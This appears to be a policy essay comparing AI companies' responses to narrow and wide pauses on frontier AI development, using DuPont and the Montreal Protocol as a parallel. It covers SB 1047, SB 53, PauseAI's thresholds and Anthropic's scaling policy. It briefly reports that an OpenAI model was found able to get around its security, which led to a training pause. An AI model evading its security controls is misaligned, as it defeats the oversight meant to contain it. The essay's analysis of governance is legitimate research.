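The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and resisted regulation for most of the decade after 1974. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes DuPont's later change of position largely to its commercial interests. In the late 1970s the United States phased out most uses of CFCs in spray cans, while European governments let companies such as Britain's ICI keep selling them for that use. Because of the American restrictions, DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and were left with too many factories, so prices stagnated.

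DuPont had meanwhile found possible substitutes, but they were expensive and customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were available. In the early 1980s DuPont stopped funding the research. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and stricter American rules began to look inevitable. In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It insisted that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", and said that with the right incentives it could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years.

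An international limit would create a market for those substitutes. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, companies expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. If sales volume fell by half and the price rose fivefold, revenue would still be two and a half times as high. Buyers had little reason to resist because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont also wanted assurance that the treaty would not give its European rivals an advantage, and American officials provided it.

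The company described its motives differently. In early March 1988 its chairman wrote that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after an international scientific team had found unexpectedly large ozone losses, DuPont announced that it would aim to phase out CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. A manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont made the main decision in 1986, when it had already begun to move towards substitutes. Both accounts could be partly true. The new evidence explains the timing well, and the prospect of selling substitutes explains why a company with $600 million in yearly CFC sales accepted that evidence so readily.

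Smith (1998) writes that DuPont lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for stronger cuts than governments had originally planned. That seems true only of the end of the period, given what the chairman was still saying in March 1988. Before then, DuPont accepted a 50% cut mainly because it feared something worse. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while American regulators wanted ten, and it preferred a diluted treaty to a strict domestic law.

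The partial cuts therefore help explain DuPont's support, but only in combination with the threat of that law. A company compares a narrow limit with what it expects to happen without one. AI companies in the United States have had less to fear, since President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. If the alternative to a narrow pause is no pause, their support depends much more on how narrow the pause is.

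The lack of substitutes is an even bigger problem. A company that stops training frontier models has no safer product to sell at five times the price. It can keep selling its existing models, but so can its rivals. The closest parallel to DuPont may be a chip designer with a good inference-only chip, which would gain a market if governments restricted ordinary chips, or a developer whose safety methods were so far ahead that strict standards would bring it customers. CFCs were also a small and not very profitable part of DuPont's business, whereas a company like Anthropic does little besides AI.

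Other features of the ozone case apply better to AI. Fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the market, and the leading one would accept strict limits only if they also applied to its rivals. But violations were easier to detect than they would be for AI, because governments could collect figures on production and trade, and scientists could measure the chemicals in the air.

### How a partial limit became a nearly complete one

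The original protocol was too weak to solve the problem. Time reported that its 50% cut would reduce world production of CFCs by only 35% by 1999. DuPont's own analysis found that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if the cuts took effect in five years instead of ten. But ozone loss builds up gradually, so weak limits still did some good while governments negotiated stronger ones. Weak limits on AI would not have this benefit if a single model could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

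From the start, the treaty required governments to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If they couldn't reach consensus, two-thirds of the members voting could tighten the limits on listed chemicals, provided that those in favor accounted for at least half of all members' consumption of those chemicals. The tighter limits then bound every member. A similar majority could add new chemicals. No single country had a veto like the one that blocked the wider test ban.

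In London in 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. They revised the treaty at four more meetings by 1999 (United Nations Environment Programme, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2000). Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement "only a partial, and in many ways unsatisfactory solution" and gives much of the credit to what followed. By 2018 the protocol had halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

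The widening hurt some of the companies that had supported the narrow version. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs, which damage ozone less and were not on the original list. In 1990 Congress limited them too, and provided for an eventual ban on the most widely used one. It also taxed the extra profits that companies made as CFCs became scarce. An AI developer that knows this history might ask for a guarantee that a narrow pause will stay narrow. Granting one would make the pause easier to accept, but it would give up the power to revise the rules, which made the Montreal Protocol work.

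## How AI companies have responded to narrower and wider proposals

Between 2024 and the end of 2026, AI companies had to respond to proposals ranging from published safety plans to a permanent ban on superintelligence. The narrower proposals won more support, as we would expect if narrowing a pause makes companies more willing to accept it, but support can require little of a company. An executive can praise a proposal's aims, endorse the proposal itself, promise to do something specific, or take action that requires the company to give up time or money. Only the last gives rivals much reason to trust the company to keep to a pause.

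Several proposals in the table would not have paused anything, but they show how companies respond to milder restraints.

| Proposal | Scope | What it would stop | Companies or leaders in favor | Companies or leaders against | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Models using over 10²⁶ FLOP and costing over $100 million | Release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously | OpenAI, Google, Meta | The governor vetoed it |
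| SB 53, California, 2025 | Models using over 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing | Anthropic; Meta, mildly | OpenAI wanted other ways to comply | It became law |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | AI far beyond human ability | All work to build it, until scientists and the public agree | No head of a leading developer signed | Few replied | Companies carried on |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated AI development | Nothing yet | Anthropic, OpenAI | None known | OpenAI paused some training in August after a security incident |
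| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Frontier developers, then governments | Nothing at first, then unchecked progress | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Musk; Microsoft, partly | Meta, Nvidia | Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators |
| Casar and Sanders bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence and other advanced AI | The first permanently, the second until Congress regulates it | None known | Amodei rejects even a pause | Congress had not passed it by December |
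| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies' own safety controls | Nothing | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None known | No enforcement followed |
| Pachocki's limits, November 2026 | Models beyond an agreed score | Further progress until monitoring improves | OpenAI | None known | Microsoft published a comparable score |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Early use of new models in AI research, and models that fail safety standards | Anthropic | None known among frontier developers | Anthropic delayed a training run and adopted a 14-day wait |

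### Two bills in California

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed a way to shut down a covered model completely before starting to train it. The developer would also have needed a written safety plan and yearly outside audits, and could not have released a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, but Musk said the state should probably pass it.

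In July 2024, Anthropic said it would support California's SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. In August, legislators dropped a planned state agency from the bill and limited the penalties developers could face before any harm occurred. Within days, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Little else changed in those weeks, so the amendments probably explain the shift. But they mainly made the bill less burdensome and left its coverage of large models almost unchanged. OpenAI, Google and Meta still did not support the bill.

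Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, partly because he thought it covered too little. He warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A rule can therefore lose support from the people who must enact it if it is made narrower.

California's SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on dangerous releases that were in an earlier bill, SB 1047. It instead requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of state rules. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

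The two bills used the same compute threshold, so the warmer response to SB 53 reflects its lighter burden more than any difference in scope. A company can also comply without changing much. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one for its real decisions.

### From a prohibition to a request for brakes

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence was much wider. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) describes the statement's supporters as scientists, policymakers and actors. Briefly's *AI experts push to pause superintelligence* counts more than 800 initial signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The heads of the leading developers didn't sign. Fear of legal penalties can't explain their absence, because the statement wasn't binding.

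Nine months later, many people inside those companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Altman didn't sign, but he said the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to AFP's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare*.

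The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, and could still oppose every pause currently proposed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that many signatories don't want a pause. Employees also don't speak for their employers. Zhao signed in July, but in September Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown.

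The government had given companies another reason to want an orderly system. Nolan describes two months in which officials restricted frontier models with few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that expects more of these orders may prefer an agreed procedure even if it doesn't want to slow down.

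Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports a much wider request. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause AI development, and warned that lawmakers would step in if nobody acted. None of the three companies stopped development altogether. OpenAI announced a partial pause later that month, but for its own security reasons rather than because of Sanders' letter.

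### The replies to Amodei's September essay

Amodei's September essay drew faster and warmer replies. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. But some of their leaders were considerably more supportive than others.

Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" but said that this did not mean stopping. He promised to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had. Hassabis endorsed the direction but said that "the details need working through" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" without making a commitment.

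Musk's record is a good reason to discount short endorsements. He signed the 2023 letter and launched xAI less than four months later. In August 2026 he joined the heads of Meta and Nvidia in opposing a proposed self-regulating body. His own narrow idea was to give competitors a week or two to examine each new model. If companies had to wait for that review before release, it would be a short partial pause on releases.

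Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators, but did not want a handful of companies to control the effort. Zuckerberg objected to coordination itself. He said each company already had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, and faced significant liability if it didn't. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also thought market forces were enough and wanted no new laws.

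Zuckerberg's objection is hard to meet by narrowing a pause, because he thinks companies should set their own pace, and even a pause on one activity would require them to act jointly. Huang might accept a narrow limit that companies adopted individually, but apparently not one imposed by law. Both seem to care more about how a limit is adopted than about how much work it stops.

The favourable replies may also be less of a response to Amodei's particular plan than their timing suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had called in writing for regulation of frontier AI. Some of the agreement expressed in September therefore repeated positions the three had taken before Amodei published his essay.

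### The accord and the ban

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord, which called for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". Meta and Nvidia signed two weeks after their leaders rejected a coordinated slowdown. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators. The accord did not require any company to delay a model or give anyone the power to enforce its terms.

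That same month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place (Common Dreams, 2026). No frontier developer is known to have endorsed it, and TheWrap predicts that none would accept the ban.

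The accord and the bill make a better comparison than proposals from different years, because the companies faced both within a few weeks, after the same security incidents and under the same president. The accord demanded less and won much more support. But it was voluntary and stopped nothing, while the bill would be binding and in part permanent, so the comparison doesn't show how the companies would respond to a binding pause on one activity for a fixed time.

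A less demanding bill might offer better evidence. In July, Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Bill, which would require developers to keep a technical means of slowing or shutting down a dangerous model, a requirement similar to one in SB 1047. If OpenAI, Google and Meta took public positions on the bill, we could see whether they had become more willing to accept such a rule since 2024. Amodei's September essay didn't mention the bill.

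### The November proposals

Altman called Pachocki's November essay on perplexity "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). But Pachocki works for Altman, and had not named a first limit or a starting date. Suleyman's publication of a comparable score for a Microsoft model was more useful evidence of cooperation, because shared limits need comparable measurements, though it didn't commit Microsoft to stop at any score.

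A week later, on 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote it hours after Amodei published his second essay. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI did promise to keep publishing its progress on perplexity, which could help its competitors.

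VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite the two essays alongside statements by Hassabis and Suleyman and conclude that the companies are "begging" for someone to slow or stop them. All four leaders wanted some form of outside rules. But Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Suleyman said in an interview that there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither statement endorsed Amodei's 60- to 90-day waiting period. Altman and Brockman proposed their own limits instead and still consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

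Others thought that Amodei asked for too little. Casar wanted a ban. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that the proposed waits were too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected to approving models case by case, because nobody can reliably predict what a model might do. They feared that companies would continue dangerously with official approval. As these criticisms show, people who want stronger limits may not support a narrower proposal.

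Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for its proposals. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft in October. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. A month later, Amodei wanted the government to have wider powers and the states to be free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind, but Bullock doesn't believe it supported the draft by mistake.

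Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is a modest counterexample to Bullock's claim that everything in its lobbying record fits a company that wants as little oversight as possible. It is modest because the law is light. In the second essay, Amodei also backed three export-control bills, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. Those bills would mainly restrict rivals' access to chips, so his support is weak evidence of what limits he would accept on Anthropic.

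### Which companies slowed anything

Actions are better evidence than essays.

| Company | Position on a coordinated slowdown | Specific promise | Known delay to its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed one | Embedded evaluators and a 14-day wait | At least six weeks before a large training run, and later releases |
| OpenAI | Supported it | Embedded evaluators and published perplexity scores | Two pauses in training, after security incidents |
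| Google | Supported the direction | The White House accord | None announced |
| Meta | Opposed it | The White House accord | Months before releasing Muse |
| xAI | Musk supported it | The White House accord | None announced |
| Microsoft | Supported pacing in general | None known | None announced |

OpenAI paused some training in September, just after finding that one of its models could get around its security. It says the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it must make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. A careful company might have stopped to fix the security problem even if no one had proposed a pause, so the episode is weak evidence of support for a general rule. It does show that OpenAI can stop some training for a while and survive.

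Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence because no incident forced it. Lotz reports that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. UA.News notes that the smaller experiments Anthropic continued would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also chose the length and scope of its delay, and a company that accepts a pause it designed might still reject one whose terms a rival or regulator set.

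AI companies have only partly kept their promise to admit evaluators. thezvi credits them with letting evaluators in but says they have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. If protecting secrets limits even this promise, it would probably also limit how closely the companies let anyone inspect a joint pause.

Google and xAI don't appear to have announced any delay in training or release in response to these proposals, though they may have slowed some work privately. TheWrap points out that in July Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned 2026 investment, largely for AI, from at most $190 billion to at least $195 billion. The increase is poor evidence that Google ignored Amodei's essay, because it came before the essay and pays for computers that serve customers as well as those that train models. It would, however, make a later slowdown more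 expensive.

Meta rejected an industry-wide slowdown but had already delayed its Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that companies can act responsibly without coordination. Meta delayed the model's release, so it may have kept improving the model throughout. Even so, Meta most openly opposed a joint slowdown and reported a longer delay than some companies that supported one. A company's view of a coordinated pause evidently doesn't reliably predict what it does with its own models.

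Continued progress also doesn't prove that a company's support was insincere. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's calls for restraint with METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of progress. But much of the period METR studied came before Amodei's September essay. A company can also sincerely want a joint slowdown and keep working at full speed until its rivals agree to one.

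### Other explanations for the pattern

AI companies support wider proposals less, but those proposals also differ in other ways. The next table sorts the main proposals by what they would stop and whether they had legal force.

| | Voluntary | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| Stops nothing immediately | White House accord: six companies signed | SB 53: Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta was mildly positive |
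| Stops one activity for a limited time | A wait before using new models in AI research: Anthropic adopted 14 days | Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait: an outline, not yet a bill |
| Stops most frontier development or all work on superintelligence | 2025 statement: no head of a leading developer signed | Casar and Sanders bill: no developer is known to support it |

The table contains almost no evidence on whether companies would support a binding pause on one activity, which is the most important case for anyone designing a partial pause. Amodei supports such a pause, but other developers have not had to take a position on an actual bill. The broad support in the top row shows that companies will accept procedures and transparency, but not that they would accept a law that slowed their progress even slightly.

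Timing may also explain some of the difference in responses. The superintelligence statement came out nine months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the accord came two months after the disclosure. Altman didn't sign the statement in 2025, but by November 2026 he wanted limits on superintelligence. His proposal is looser than the prohibition in the statement, so its narrower scope may partly explain the change. But the incidents and the growing abilities of OpenAI's models could also have changed his mind, and they might have made him more open to a wide pause.

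Politics changed between Amodei's two essays. In September, President Trump dismissed concerns about AI, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency regulation would lose the race to China. In November, Democrats won control of Congress, which made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. A company that expects a strict law has a reason to propose a milder one, as DuPont did with CFCs, so an endorsement in November may be weaker evidence of real support than the same endorsement in September.

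Share offerings gave companies further reasons to support or oppose a slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay, and the second appeared 11 days after trading began. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted by TheWrap, said that investors were paying partly for Anthropic's reputation for safety. A slowdown could also lower expectations of how quickly the company must release new models. But investors who want fast growth might dislike a delayed flagship model. Anthropic's share price rose by more than 10% on the day of the second essay, but it had fallen the week before, so we can't tell from the rise what investors thought of the delay.

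Altman said in September that he would postpone OpenAI's share offering because of safety concerns, and that he felt no pressure to go public. If that is true, a desire to please new investors explains OpenAI's support less well than it explains Anthropic's. Postponing the offering may have been costly, but it did not slow any training.

Finally, the supporters may not have agreed to the same thing. Altman, Hassabis and Musk could all endorse a slower pace because nobody had to say how much slower. Once somebody names a threshold, each company can calculate what it would lose, and some may withdraw their support. This was less of a problem for the wide proposals, because a company could easily see that a ban on superintelligence would apply to its plans. The apparent advantage of narrow proposals may therefore be partly due to their vagueness.

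### How to test the effect of scope

Bullock suggests writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic whether it would support the bill. Testing whether scope affects support would require two versions of the bill and answers from every frontier developer. Both versions should specify the same companies, start date, duration, inspectors, penalties and exit condition. One might stop only large pre-training runs for six months, while the other might also stop post-training and research into better methods. Each company would testify to Congress about which versions it supports, which would make a later change of position embarrassing.

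The companies should answer privately and at the same time, because they influence one another. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all replied to Amodei within hours, so their answers were hardly independent. A government agency could collect the answers and publish them together, which would also reduce the risk of companies breaking competition law by negotiating with one another.

There are so few frontier developers that the result would need careful reading. A company that accepted both versions, or neither, would give no evidence that scope mattered. Some might accept only the narrow version, and others only the wide one if they thought that the narrow one leaked too much to be worthwhile. If scope made no difference, these two outcomes would be equally likely. The probability that all *k* companies with different answers would favor the narrow version by chance is then

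(1/2)^*k*.

The probability is 12.5% with three such companies and about 1.6% with six. A clear result would therefore require nearly every frontier developer to take part and most of them to change their answer when the scope changed.

Even this test would not show whether a company objects to a pause's scope or to the progress it would lose, because stopping more activities usually slows progress more. Adding a third version, a shorter wide pause, could help. Suppose a company expects to lose a tenth of its normal progress while large training runs stop, and three-tenths while research and post-training stop as well. It would then lose 0.6 months of progress under either a six-month narrow pause or a two-month wide one. If it accepted both but refused a six-month wide pause, it would be objecting to the amount of lost progress. If it accepted only the narrow pause, it would be objecting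 to something about the wider scope itself, such as the inspection of its research.

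## Deciding whether to state the scope as public policy

Someone who favours a narrow pause must decide whether to announce its scope and how precisely to define it. An advocate might privately want all frontier development to stop but publicly ask only for a limit on large training runs. A company might announce that it supports "pacing" without naming anything it would stop. The employees' statement of July 2026 was similarly vague. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, count more than 1,300 signatures, but they had to work out what "pacing" meant and implied before they could judge the statement. The vague wording probably helped it attract signatures, since people who would disagree about any particular limit could all sign.

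### PauseAI's published scope

The campaign group PauseAI gives much more detail. PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty under which nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it met any of these conditions:

- It has more than 10¹² parameters.
- Its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Its developer expects it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

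Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay outside the scope. An international agency would approve new training runs above a much smaller size, perhaps a billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice the compute limit, so the compute condition would also cover some models weaker than GPT-4.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains the group's choices. The agency could approve some large runs because researchers may need to study bigger systems to learn how to make them safe. The capability condition is meant to catch small models that better methods have made dangerous, though PauseAI admits a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. The group deliberately leaves "narrow" undefined because companies would have a strong incentive to stretch any definition. The pause would have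 no fixed length. PauseAI also supports limits on better chips and algorithms, which go considerably beyond its headline request.

### The case for stating the scope

A published scope might reassure companies outside it. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic researcher, makes this argument for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company promises to hold back more capable models until it has the safeguards they require. If limits apply only above a capability threshold, open-source developers below it have less reason to object, and so do people who doubt that language models will ever reach it.

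But a company may object to a law for reasons other than the burden on itself. Brivael Le Pogam co-founded Argil, an AI video start-up that Amodei's proposed law would almost certainly exempt. He still called the plan "Skynet with a press office", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks the leading companies would write the rules and shut others out, and that nobody would control the regulator. Exempting small companies doesn't answer either complaint. He is only one founder, though, and founders reassured by the exemption would have had little reason to speak up.

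Rivals probably gain more from a clear definition. In the earlier example of two equal developers, with no commercial prize for continuing alone, each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If *r* is the probability that its rival pauses, a company should pause when

91*r* + 88.5(1 − *r*) > 90.5*r* + 90(1 − *r*),

which is true if *r* is above 75%. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its rival will keep a promise to pause, but only 80% sure that they both mean the same thing by a pause. Multiplying the two gives 72%, so the company carries on. If they agreed on a definition, the figure would rise to 90% and the company would pause.

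However, whoever publishes a definition first may choose one that favours them. For instance, a perplexity limit that didn't adjust for differences between tokenisers would have been stricter for some of OpenAI's rivals than for OpenAI. A precise definition also gives companies more to disagree about.

Legislators can use a public definition as a first draft. *RSPs are pauses done right* argues that governments can enact a specific policy but can't act on a "nebulous" call for a pause. Williams and Freund provide some evidence for this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, where they report that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

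A legislator could also get a draft privately from a think tank, so publication isn't essential. Companies' existing practices may matter more than anything published. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that policymakers care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry. A company that has already paused some of its work is therefore more persuasive than one that has only described a pause.

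Outsiders also need a stated scope, because they can't tell whether a company has broken a rule it never announced. But many published rules are too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

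The law may encourage this vagueness. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, so a developer can lower its risk of fines by promising less. An exact number can also make a promise look easier to check than it is. For example, Anthropic commits to a 14-day wait, but Anthropic itself decides what the rule covers.

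### The case against

Campaigners fear that a narrow request will become the most they can win. In the earlier example, a narrow pause cut the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points and a wide one by six. Suppose a request for the narrow pause succeeds half the time, so it is worth 1.5 points on average. A request for the wide pause succeeds only 10% of the time, but with probability *c* it leads legislators to compromise on the narrow pause. It is then worth

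0.1 × 6 + 3*c* = 0.6 + 3*c* points,

which is more than 1.5 if *c* is above 30%. On these numbers, an advocate should ask for the narrow pause only if she thinks a wider request would seldom end in a compromise.

PauseAI expects a compromise whatever it asks for. It warns that a bad one could be worse than no pause, for example if one country paused and less careful ones continued, or if nobody enforced an international agreement. It therefore tries to be consistent and clear about what it wants. Amodei tries to avoid the problem by presenting his principles as a minimum and asking Congress to let states go further. Calling a rule a minimum doesn't ensure that anyone will strengthen it, but an advocate can ask for a procedure for strengthening it, like the one that let governments tighten the Montreal Protocol.

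With a public limit, developers also know how far they can go. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a company can plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ and work on making the resulting model as capable as possible. Common Dreams reports a similar worry from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, who says Amodei's plan would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". But a company that stops just short of a well-placed limit has done what the designer wanted, so setting the limit below the dangerous level is a better remedy than hiding it. Secrecy is more useful for the tests, where a regulator can publish the standard and keep the questions secret.

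The public may conclude that everything outside a pause is safe. A scope statement can include a correction, but few people will read it. Legal liability offers better protection. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. A company would then still be liable for careless work that the pause allowed.

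When a company pauses alone, announcing the pause can help its rivals by telling them what it has stopped doing and for how long. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see another's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". If the company said nothing, rivals might still find out when its next model was late, and the company would give up the recruiting advantage that Amodei claims for visible restraint. Anthropic made a reasonable compromise in November by announcing its delay after it had begun, which gave rivals less time to plan around it.

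Finally, a fixed definition goes out of date. PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, so the threshold barely changed but became easier to measure. By then Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-72B, which it said scored 86.1%. By the rule of thumb, training that model took about 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (72.7 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens), which is below PauseAI's compute limit. PauseAI had originally asked developers not to take the next step beyond GPT-4, but by 2025 it was asking them not to train a kind of model that anyone could already download.

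Whoever writes a definition can revise it, but outsiders then have to judge whether they have learned something or given in to pressure. It would help to say at the start who may change the definition, how often, and on what grounds.

### Whether to admit wanting more

Some people ask for a narrow pause only because they think a wide one is out of reach. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe accuse many of them of dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe describe a line of reasoning that they say they have heard too often:

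1. It would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence stopped, but that is infeasible.
2. I will therefore ask for something feasible.
3. If I admit what I really want, people will take me less seriously.
4. I will therefore be tactical in what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

They reply that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, and they think it is also bad strategy. People have often told them that their view is a minority one even among those who work on AI safety. They blame this on colleagues who privately agree but speak up mainly for milder measures, which makes a full stop look more extreme and so less feasible.

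One commenter answered that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference elsewhere. Another asked whether most people at AI laboratories believe in a full stop, since if they don't, they aren't hiding anything. Both are good replies, but the first doesn't answer the main charge, because Leahy and Gabe are attacking people who do hide their preference. Honesty requires people who want a full stop to say so when they argue for something narrower, but it doesn't require anyone to campaign for a full stop.

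Advocates can say publicly that they want more than a proposal offers, whether or not they support it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in TIME in 2023 that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that he hadn't signed the letter calling for one because it asked for too little. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was promoting responsible scaling policies as a compromise with people who disagreed. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, so readers could allow for his interests.

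Karnofsky was unsure whether a partial pause would be good. He thought an American law against training runs beyond the existing frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next administration was likely to overturn it and enforcement was patchy. Both pauses might cover the same training runs, so an advocate who says only which activity should stop leaves out much of what determines whether the pause is worth having.

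Amodei has openly rejected a wide pause as infeasible and undesirable. Whether a pause is feasible depends partly on what people like him say, because other developers are less likely to expect a joint pause if the head of Anthropic has ruled it out. Zvi suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if every relevant party joined.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. This is vague as a public commitment, since he doesn't say what evidence would convince the company or who would decide. His waiting period is much clearer, which made it easier to criticise. Yoon could object that 60 to 90 days was too short, but nobody could make such a specific complaint about the employees' statement. Bernie Sanders rejected the whole approach, saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off.

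### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic made the best-known public promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

A footnote at first allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

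Version 3.0 dropped the promise in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay work only in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
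- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

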